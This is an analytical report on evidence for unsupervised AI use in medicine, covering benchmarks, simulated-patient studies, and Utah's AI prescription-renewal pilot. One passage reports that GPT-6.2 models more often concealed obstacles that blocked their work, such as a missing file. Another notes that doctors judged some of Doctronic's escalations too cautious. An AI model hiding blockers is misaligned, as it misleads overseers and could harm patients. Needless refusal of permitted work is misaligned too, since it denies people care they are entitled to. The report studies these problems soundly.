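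Developers can also reduce guessing. When the test came out, even the best models scored just above 0, meaning that they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On an earlier version of the test, the rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a newer version without the questions that had become too easy, so it doesn't show that the model guesses more than its predecessor.

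A model might also hide failures other than not knowing a fact. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The tests weren't clinical, but the same behaviour would be dangerous in a hospital. An agent that couldn't open the letter about the pregnant woman's penicillin reaction might order amoxicillin without mentioning the letter.

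### Confidence in a whole chain

None of these results measures how well a model's confidence tracks its errors on a multi-step clinical case. MedQA mixes one-step and multi-step questions, and Freyer and colleagues don't separate them. AA-Omniscience tests single facts. The results on hints concern a different problem from a missing or misapplied fact.

Good results on single questions might not carry over to whole cases. JEV kept 68.9% of its answers, and 98.3% of those were right. Suppose a case consisted of five such questions, with independent results, and the system acted alone only if all five answers passed the cut-off. It would handle about 16% of cases by itself (0.689⁵), and about 8% of those would contain an error (1 − 0.983⁵). Clustering would probably make the true figures better, but the 1.7% error rate among kept answers is clearly not the error rate per patient.

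A model's confidence in a late step may also depend on an earlier mistake. If a model misdiagnoses the pregnant woman's pneumonia as a cold, it can then assign very high confidence to the correct claim that a cold needs no antibiotic. That confidence doesn't indicate whether the diagnosis was right. A confidence check can also miss omissions, the main failure on patients' records, because everything the model did write may deserve high confidence.

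Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested multi-step reasoning outside medicine, using 1,500 questions on general knowledge, programming and mathematics that each needed about four or five facts. They first asked models about each fact separately, ten times. Models tended to get a fact right almost every time or almost never, and Feng and colleagues conclude that models are "clearly aware" of what they don't know. That doesn't follow, because a model with old training data might name Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister all ten times, which would count as zero right answers but show no awareness of a gap.

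Feng and colleagues then supplied the missing facts. This helped surprisingly little, partly because the models sometimes reasoned wrongly even when they had taken in the facts. Checking a model's confidence in each fact would not detect such a failure. The models were small or from 2025, so the strongest current ones may do better.

Researchers could answer part of the medical question without rerunning any model. Freyer and colleagues have published the decision models' answers and probabilities for every MedQA question, and Thapa and colleagues' classifier can label those questions as reasoning or knowledge. If JEV's selective error rate on the reasoning questions were much higher than its overall rate of 1.7%, the overall rate would be a poor guide to multi-step work. Testing whole cases would require a new experiment, in which the model gives one confidence score for its entire plan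 and researchers compare that score with case-level accuracy.

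## Do models match doctors on whole cases?

In simulations, the best AI systems now diagnose whole cases more accurately than doctors given the same cases. The strongest evidence comes from two 2026 studies, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. In both, the system had to question a simulated patient and order its own tests, so the results suggest that weakness on chain benchmarks may not carry over to clinical work. But the comparisons have flaws, most of which favour the systems.

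### MIRA: from first question to hospital admission

*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Kather and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that works in a sealed simulation of a hospital's electronic record system. It takes the patient's history, requests examination findings, orders tests and scans, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, plans operations and decides whether to admit the patient. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that MIRA can choose from more than 85,000 options.

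MIRA, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, worked through 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one American academic hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung.

A second language model plays the patient. Its answers match the history that doctors wrote down at the time, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. MIRA can't examine anyone, so it receives the original doctors' examination findings. If it orders a test the patient never had, the system returns "N/A".

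Ten doctors worked in the same simulated system on 311 of the cases. Kather and colleagues started with four residents (doctors still in specialist training) and two specialists. The journal's reviewers objected that this group couldn't represent experienced emergency doctors, so the team added four board-certified doctors with 7 to 11 years of experience. MIRA's diagnoses were more accurate than those of both groups, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026).

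The team reasonably defends its first group as typical of Germany, where residents provide much of the daily emergency care and there is no board certification in emergency medicine. But the answer key comes from an American hospital, and local habits affect which drugs and tests a doctor chooses.

### What MIRA's other scores measure

The journal also published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies. They include these scores from the first submission, when the comparison group was the original six doctors.

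| Share of items in the patient's record that were also ordered | MIRA | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | 51.1% | 34.6% |
| Procedures | 52.8% | 37.0% |
| Drugs the patient already took at home | 94.6% | 5.1% |

The gap on home drugs is mostly an artefact of the scoring. Many doctors wrote "continue home medications", which is normal in an emergency department, but the scoring counted this as zero matches. Once the team gave credit for the phrase, the board-certified doctors' decisions matched the record 88.5% of the time. If MIRA's score stayed at 94.6%, its lead fell from about 90 points to about 6. The task also requires little reasoning, because the simulated patient can supply the list of drugs.

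The blood-test scores are harder to interpret. One reviewer worried that MIRA was more accurate simply because it ordered more tests, which costs money and can produce misleading results. The team replied that MIRA's extra orders were blood tests, which do little harm, not scans. The doctors in the comparison ordered only about a third of the blood tests that the patients' own doctors had ordered. Hospitals may order too many tests, but doctors may also do less for a simulated patient than for a real one, in which case the comparison understates what they can do.

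A board-certified doctor reviewed more than 450 of MIRA's prescriptions for problems such as allergies, drug interactions and doses too high for patients with weak kidneys. The doctor found occasional duplicate prescriptions and errors in instructions, and the team judged MIRA's performance safe on the measures it checked. This is useful evidence about treatment, which most diagnostic studies leave out.

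The choice of cases is the most serious limitation. The team selected patients using both their first emergency diagnosis and their final diagnosis, to exclude people whose working diagnosis on admission was completely different. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes the cases in which an early mistake can do the most damage. The selection also probably makes the set easier than ordinary emergency work, because the original doctors had roughly the right diagnosis from the start for nearly every patient.

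### MAI-DxO: paying for each test

Microsoft's MAI-DxO takes on much harder cases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain the method in an early version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test called SDBench, which works as follows:

1. The system reads two or three sentences about the patient.
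2. It asks questions or orders specific tests. A "gatekeeper", a language model with the full case file, reveals only what the system asked for and refuses vague requests.
3. A program adds up the cost, at $300 for each visit plus a US health system's listed price for each test.
4. The system commits to one diagnosis. Another language model scores it from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

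MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, the second picks tests that would distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks for inconsistencies.

The *Science* paper of October 2026 added a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these results:

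| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, so they struggled with the difficult cases partly because they knew too little about rare diseases. They were generalists working alone. A generalist would normally refer such a patient to specialists, but the study included no specialist teams. The result shows that MAI-DxO has far more information about rare diseases than a generalist does, but it is weaker evidence that the system reasons better.

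On the emergency cases, the gap falls from 47 points to 33, but the doctors score only 47%, which is surprisingly low for typical patients. They may do worse when they have to type requests to a gatekeeper, or the scoring may penalize them for details that wouldn't change the treatment.

The five-doctor arrangement improves accuracy less than the publicity suggests, at least with a strong model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 alone scored 78.6% at an average cost of $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO, it scored 79.9% at $2,397, compared with $2,963 for the human doctors. A more expensive setting raised the score to 85.5%, and the average gain across different companies' models was 11 points. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) also reports that the arrangement helps only a little in emergencies, so the 80% there is probably due mostly to the underlying model.

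MAI-DxO's savings are easier to see. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* describes a case of hand-sanitiser poisoning in which MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis for $795, while another approach spent $3,431 and got it wrong. In the *Science* version, a cost-saving setting scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. The costs are list prices for simulated tests, so a hospital might save more or less.

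SDBench and MIRA's simulation handle missing tests differently. When a system orders a test that isn't in the case file, the SDBench gatekeeper invents a plausible result. Nori and colleagues had tried answering "Not Available", but the system could infer from this that it was on the wrong track. In MIRA's simulation, Kather and colleagues kept "N/A" because an invented result could be badly wrong for a patient with several diseases and dozens of drugs. Both objections are reasonable. Physicians reviewed 508 of the SDBench gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

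A smaller study suggests the same conclusion as these two. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, had an agent manage four simulated emergencies that involved text, sound and images. They compared it with an expert emergency physician and more than 14,000 attempts by medical students. The agent stabilised the patients and solved complex cases, but four scenarios are too few to show how often it would fail.

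### When models stop asking too soon

Other interactive tests have found much weaker performance. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) bases its test on the oral exams that medical students take. The model asks about symptoms and examination findings, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. The cases all come from published case reports. The abstract mentions 1,152, but 990 remained after doctors reviewed them.

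The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model's top diagnosis was right. The last column gives the results when the model received all the information at once.

| Model | Before ordering tests | After ordering tests | With the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 35 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 32 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 23 | 61 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10 | 16 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 23 | 52 |
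| Qwen3 | 10 | 21 | 47 |

Every model lost at least 26 points when it had to gather the information itself. The scoring was strict, requiring a match with a standard diagnostic code, but the same rule applied in every column. The models made few requests, averaging 5.5 to 8.9 turns per case. Chiu and colleagues found that the models tended to settle on an early idea, stop before they had enough evidence, order unsuitable tests and overlook dangerous conditions. Some of the loss may come from the program that matched requests to findings, since a request it failed to match would look like one the model never made.

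The models were also overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence in its final diagnoses was 77%, yet the right disease was among its top five only 48% of the time.

Braitsch and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on their 20 invented blood-cancer cases, at 68.1% overall, and the 32 models averaged 56.3%. Models made an average of 7.5 requests for information in the first round but only 1.8 in the last. The share of available information they obtained fell from 57% to 26%. As a result, many models chose a long-term treatment without seeing genetic results that should have guided the choice.

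Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher (a correlation of 0.69). A better model may both ask more and know more, so this correlation alone doesn't show that asking more would help. But in Ling's experiment, better-chosen facts more than doubled GPT-5.5's accuracy, which suggests that the information itself matters.

These failures were hard to detect from the written reasoning. On a standard scale for clinical reasoning, 91% of the samples reached the level considered high quality, and the graders marked an error in fewer than 9%. The results report a positive correlation of 0.56 between reasoning quality and accuracy, although the abstract describes the two as "decorrelated". Better reasoning tended to go with better answers, but a high reasoning score did not guarantee a correct one.

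Neither study reports scores for doctors, who might also have stopped too soon. Stopping early doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of language models. In SDBench, o3 ordered thousands of dollars' worth of tests when it was told to ask enough to reach a diagnosis, and MIRA ordered more blood tests than the humans it was compared with. Differences in the instructions and models probably explain much of the difference between these results.

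### NOHARM: how often is the advice dangerous?

A model can diagnose a patient correctly and still give harmful advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor could take for these patients, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. Experts then rated how much each action would help or harm the patient, with three ratings per action.

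Depending on the model, up to 22.2% of cases involved a recommendation that could cause severe harm. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases for the best models and more than 40 for the worst. The error count can exceed the number of affected patients because one case may contain several errors.

Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. In a later version of the study, with 28 models, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Rating every option can reveal these omissions, which a benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would miss.

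In the NOHARM study, the best models scored higher on safety than the generalist doctors, which could support unsupervised use in a hospital that cares only about replacing an average generalist. But 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases is a lot, and in ordinary care a specialist's reply goes to a doctor who knows the patient and can question it.

### What simulated cases leave out

Every case needs an answer key, so researchers choose patients whose disease somebody eventually identified. But many patients never get a firm diagnosis, and many have nothing serious. A set of only sick people can't show how often a system would diagnose disease in healthy people. The MIRA study initially included only patients admitted to hospital. The team later added 80 cases of pneumonia or lung clots to test whether MIRA could decide who should go home.

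Cases with complete information also don't test whether a model will wait when it needs more information. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,005 cancer decisions, including some where the right response was to ask for a missing result. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as seven more cautious models, and didn't score higher overall.

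Their main finding is less reliable. All nine models failed on the same 42.1% of the items, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a limit on what current models can do together. But 419 of the items take the right answer from what a doctor did in a published case report, and such reports favour unusual treatments. All nine models failed on 66.4% of these items, compared with 35.7% of the items based on guidelines. The guideline failures were concentrated in questions about which treatment pathway applies, an early step that later decisions depend on. Wrong answer keys may also explain some of these failures, since a language model helped to write the items.

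One of MIRA's reviewers called its simulated patient a "perfect historian" because its answers come from a summary that a doctor wrote after the fact, whereas real patients may describe their symptoms badly. The pregnant woman with pneumonia might say only that "some antibiotic" once made her ill. A simulated patient built from her discharge letter would name penicillin and describe the swelling in her throat, so another doctor would already have done the hardest part of taking her history. In response, Kather and colleagues checked 933 of the simulated patient's answers and tried to trick it into revealing too much. The reviewer was satisfied that it was robust, but it could answer reliably and still describe its symptoms more clearly than a real patient would.

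**Missing records.** The MIRA team excluded 26 of 600 sampled cases because they lacked essential information. For example, some pneumonia patients had brought in chest X-rays from elsewhere that never entered the hospital's records. Nobody could have graded those cases fairly, but a model used in practice would still have to treat such patients.

A GP who isn't sure whether a patient has pneumonia or a clot can prescribe an antibiotic, explain the danger signs and see the patient again in two days. The second visit may reveal a mistake in the first. A simulation that ends with one final diagnosis leaves out follow-up, so doctors' scores don't reflect this practice. It also doesn't test whether a model would notice that the treatment had failed, and it can't measure whether patients get better.

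Some of these gaps make the doctors look worse as well as making the models look better. A doctor in a simulation can't see that a patient looks pale or call a colleague, and has to work through unfamiliar software. So even simulations that use real patients' data are a poor guide to the size of the difference between doctors and models.

### How a system can beat doctors and still fail on long chains

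A system can outperform doctors by making fewer mistakes than they do, yet still make errors in many cases. If a case has five steps and mistakes at each step are independent, a system that is 95% accurate per step gets 77% of cases entirely right, while a doctor who is 92% accurate gets 66%. Nearly a quarter of the system's cases would still contain an error.

A model can also score well on average but do poorly on long cases if most cases are short. In this invented example, 900 patients need a few simple steps and 100 need many.

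| | Short cases right | Long cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 846 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 896 of 1,000 |
| Doctors | 765 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 835 of 1,000 |

The system has the higher overall score, but it fails half of the patients with long cases, while the doctors fail 30%. The headline results for MIRA and MAI-DxO don't separate cases by the number of steps, so they can't rule out a pattern like this. MIRA's results also exclude patients whose first diagnosis was wrong, which makes such a pattern even harder to detect.

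Scoring each part of the work separately has a similar effect. In the first submission, MIRA's prescriptions matched the patient's record on dose in 95.6% of cases, timing in 92.5%, frequency in 92.8% and route (such as by mouth or by injection) in 96.3%. If these mismatches were unrelated, only about 79% of prescriptions would match on all four. Many mismatches would be harmless, and they probably cluster in the same prescriptions, but some patients in the study took more than 30 drugs. Many patients could therefore have at least one mismatch even when every part scores above 90%.

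NOHARM shows how quickly rare errors add up. Each case has about 42 options to consider, so 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases is only about one error per 300 options. That rate would look excellent as a score per decision, but it could mean serious harm to roughly one patient in eight if each error fell in a different case. Errors add up in the same way over the steps of a task, which helps to explain how GPT-5.5 could complete fewer than half of the tasks in PhysicianBench while other systems were beating doctors at diagnosis. A system can make the right diagnosis but never place the order that should follow from it.

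## Should unsupervised use be allowed before the gaps close?

Utah has already agreed to allow unsupervised use for a few narrow tasks, starting with repeat prescriptions. Neither state nor federal law lets an AI program handle prescriptions. But according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

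### What Utah permits

The state runs a regulatory sandbox. A company submits a safety plan, and the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against it for a limited time. The first agreement on prescriptions is with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and a renewal works as follows:

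1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a record of what pharmacies have dispensed.
3. It asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working.
4. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

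The system is not allowed to start patients on new drugs, change treatment plans or renew controlled substances. Its list includes about 190 drugs, from ibuprofen to blood thinners. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. The agreement removes human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
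| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Unsupervised use begins in phase 2. The state first requires consistent safety in phase 1, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no threshold for passing.

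Phase 1 is also too small to detect rare mistakes. If one renewal in 500 were seriously wrong, there would be about a 61% chance that Phase 1's 250 renewals included no serious errors. A common rule of thumb is that after n cases without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 250 cases that is 1.2%, or 12 seriously wrong renewals in every 1,000.

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The acne service, run by Nolla Health, is the first that may issue a new prescription. It starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce,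 *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). About 40 more proposals were waiting when the state presented its *Healthcare AI* slides to its medical board.

### The first results

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026) predicted that Doctronic's pilot would "swiftly" become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous agent in medicine. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

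The 91% is the more useful figure. The second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Giving the second doctor a sample of the accepted renewals as well would have been fairer. According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is a better comparison, but the slides don't include the figures.

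Both doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If that information left out a patient's new kidney disease, they might have seen no reason to object. The reviewers were Doctronic's own, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The system declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors who reviewed the cases it escalated for clinical reasons thought 31% of those escalations were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but the phase 1 results would then come from a more cautious system than the one acting alone in phase 2.

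According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the disagreements with its doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring about phase 1, but a doctor had approved every renewal, so it is weak evidence about what would happen without that approval.

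### Patients who already rely on chatbots

Millions of people ask chatbots about their health, and many act on the answers without seeing a clinician. The best trial of such use is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) by Bean, Payne and colleagues. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any other source, such as a search engine.

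When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. These users did no better than the control group. They often left out important details and didn't always accept a correct suggestion.

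The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But most of the loss came from the conversation rather than from a lack of medical knowledge, so higher exam scores wouldn't necessarily fix it. Doctronic's system has a similar weakness, because it gets much of its information about a patient from the patient's answers.

Some people argue that unsupervised use already happens and that a regulated service would be an improvement, which is reasonable for advice. Prescribing is different because someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot still needs a clinician to get a prescription drug, and Utah's later phases would remove that check.

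### Compared with what care?

Supporters argue that unsupervised models should be compared with the care people actually get, which may be poor or absent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes this case in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics of Utah's pilot wanted Doctronic to read each patient's health record before renewing a drug. The Office replied that doctors often renew from a queue with little individual review, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see. Utah's pharmacists may also give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring a health record could shut out many of the people the service might help most. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and that it note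 their reasons if they refuse.

The Office concedes much of the case against its own argument. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know them. Past records also matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure before renewing the prescription, which Doctronic's system can't do.

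The Office's argument in the memo that records would add little safety is weak. It relies on the claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but the list includes metformin, lisinopril and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and doctors normally monitor patients on all three with blood tests. In the same memo, the Office even proposes requiring recent blood tests before the system renews certain blood thinners or the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone.

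The result of the comparison also depends on who uses the system. Suppose the system makes a harmful mistake in 3 of every 1,000 renewals, a doctor makes one in 1 of every 1,000, and going without the drug harms 20 of every 1,000 patients. The system is then much safer than no renewal but three times as dangerous as a doctor. It reduces harm overall only if more than about one in ten of its users would otherwise have gone without the drug. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The Office notes that the people who choose the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

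### The cost of waiting

Delay can harm patients too. The memo cites estimates that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription.

Taken at face value, that would be 37,500 deaths a year, but Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their drugs, and a renewal service wouldn't help them. People who skip their drugs may also be sicker or poorer to begin with, so better access wouldn't prevent every death in the estimate. The Utah Department of Commerce uses a similar argument for a pilot that renews psychiatric drugs, pointing out that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare. The pilot wouldn't help those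 residents who have never had a prescription.

Most of the time saved may not depend on removing the doctor, which is a bigger problem for the argument. A patient who waits six weeks for an appointment gains a great deal if software collects the history and a doctor approves the renewal the same afternoon. Dropping the approval would save only a few more hours. Doctronic has to report the time from request to pharmacy as a benchmark in phase 3. Reporting it in phase 1 as well would show how much delay the doctor's review causes.

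### How much does a doctor's review add?

Review can fail because the doctor accepts a wrong answer, which researchers call automation bias. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians how the biased model had reached its answer didn't reliably protect them from its errors.

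Doctors may also gain little from a model that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have overruled a correct answer, and others may never have seen one because they asked GPT-4 their own questions, while the researchers used a carefully written prompt when they tested it alone.

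Neither trial measures the most important comparison here, between how many errors a reviewing doctor corrects and how many the doctor adds. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and the doctor corrects 40% of its 50 errors but spoils 1% of its right answers. Review then prevents 20 errors and adds about 10, so it helps. If the model gets 990 cases right, the same doctor prevents 4 errors and still adds about 10. Review by the same doctor can therefore become harmful as the model improves.

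But this calculation treats all errors as equal, and a doctor is probably better at spotting a dangerous prescription than a slightly unsuitable one. In Utah, doctors questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, and a second doctor accepted about two-thirds of those renewals. Much of the questioning may therefore have been unnecessary, but it only delayed the renewals. Neither doctor accepted the other third, which is 3% of all recommended renewals. In phase 2, those would go to the pharmacy first.

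### Is a renewal really a short chain?

Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as routine work that follows a standard set of questions. If a task needs only one or two steps, errors have little chance to add up, so weakness on long chains of reasoning matters less. But the company had little direct evidence for renewals. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription, and Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote the study.

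The American College of Physicians disagrees that renewals are simple. In a letter to the state's medical board, it points out that a doctor may have to consider new symptoms, test results, and other diseases and drugs, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It opposes letting an AI system approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

Both descriptions are accurate, but for different patients. For someone in stable health, renewing lisinopril may only require confirming the dose and checking that nothing has changed. If the patient has become pregnant, the system has to find that out and connect it with lisinopril's potential to harm a fetus. The renewal then requires multi-step reasoning, and the pregnancy may not be mentioned in either the dispensing record or the conversation. So limiting which drugs the system may renew only partly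 limits how hard its cases are.

### Mistakes on rare and difficult cases

Opponents argue that a good average can hide poor results for the patients who need the most careful reasoning. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) asks for results on different groups of patients for much the same reason, though this doctor's essay is otherwise open to autonomous prescribing.

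Utah replies that the system must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. This helps only if the system recognises them, which some models do much better than others. A case may also look easy because the system has missed something. Reporting results separately for patients who have several diseases or take many drugs would address more of the objection than a general promise to escalate.

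A single model can also repeat one mistake across all the patients it handles. A GP who is wrong about a drug affects one practice, while a service that renews prescriptions for a whole state could make the same error thousands of times before anyone notices. A repeated error might be easier to detect than scattered ones, and it would be easier to correct, since the company can change one system instead of retraining thousands of doctors. But the change could introduce new errors, so each update needs its own tests.

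Doctronic plans to have a language model review every patient conversation, but a second model might not catch the repeated mistake. The cancer study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that models may share errors. A fixed rule, such as refusing to renew lisinopril when the record mentions pregnancy, would be less likely to fail in the same way as the model.

Omissions are harder still to catch. In the tests on patients' records, models more often left out a fact, a warning or an order than invented one. A pharmacist can see from the label that an AI issued a renewal and can stop it, but a prescription for the usual drug at the usual dose looks normal even if the system never asked about pregnancy. To see what was missing, a reviewing doctor would need to check the conversation against a list of required questions or the patient's record.

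### Evidence from patients and responsibility for harm

Another objection is that success in simulations isn't evidence of safety in patients. MIRA and MAI-DxO beat doctors at diagnosis on simulated cases, but neither result shows what happens when a real patient gives a vague answer. Bean and colleagues found that simulated users didn't predict the trouble that real users had. Mesko wants prospective studies, which follow patients from the start of treatment, and expects that step alone to take years.

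State officials answer that the pilot is the way to get such evidence, since nobody can know whether AI renewals are safe before trying them. This is a good argument for phase 1 but a weaker one for phase 2, because supervised renewals already show how often the system and a doctor disagree. Phase 2 mainly adds evidence on what happens to patients when nobody intervenes, and the agreement isn't well designed to collect it. None of its benchmarks compares these patients' health with that of similar patients who renewed their drugs the usual way. Doctronic has to report harm only if it learns of it, and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. Randomly assigning patients to immediate renewal or to review before renewal would give much clearer evidence.

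In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. But the board was also worried about the stage when the system would authorise refills by itself, which review in phase 1 doesn't address. The American Medical Association also prefers AI that supports doctors to AI that replaces them, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

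It was also unclear who would be responsible if a renewal injured someone. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, called the contract murky on this point. Under the agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. Patients keep their legal rights against the company, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

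The state has since proposed in its memo to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for AI renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the acne company from disclaiming any liability for harm. According to Nonalgorithmic, a draft law for 2027 would hold companies responsible as healthcare providers. Unclear responsibility is therefore a strong objection to a badly written contract but not to unsupervised use in general. Clear liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm, although it compensates patients only after they have been hurt.

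### Is closing the gap the right threshold?

The gap between a model's scores on one-step and multi-step questions is a poor test of whether it is safe to use without supervision, though much of the debate is about whether to wait until the gap closes or go ahead because it nearly has. A model that gets 80% of both kinds of question right has no gap, but it is wrong about one patient in five. It makes twenty times as many mistakes on multi-step questions as a model that does have a gap, with 99.9% of one-step questions and 99% of multi-step questions right.

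The arithmetic of unrelated mistakes makes the problem clearer. If a model gets a single fact right with probability p, then:

*Expected gap on two-fact questions = p − p² = p(1 − p)*

| Accuracy on single facts | Expected accuracy on two facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 90% | 81% | 9 |
| 99% | 98% | 1 |

A model could have a gap of 9 points whether it gets nearly all individual facts right or almost none. The gap can also shrink because a model gets worse at individual facts. The gap is useful for finding out why a model fails and for deciding which tasks not to give it, but not for setting the threshold at which a doctor may stop supervising it.

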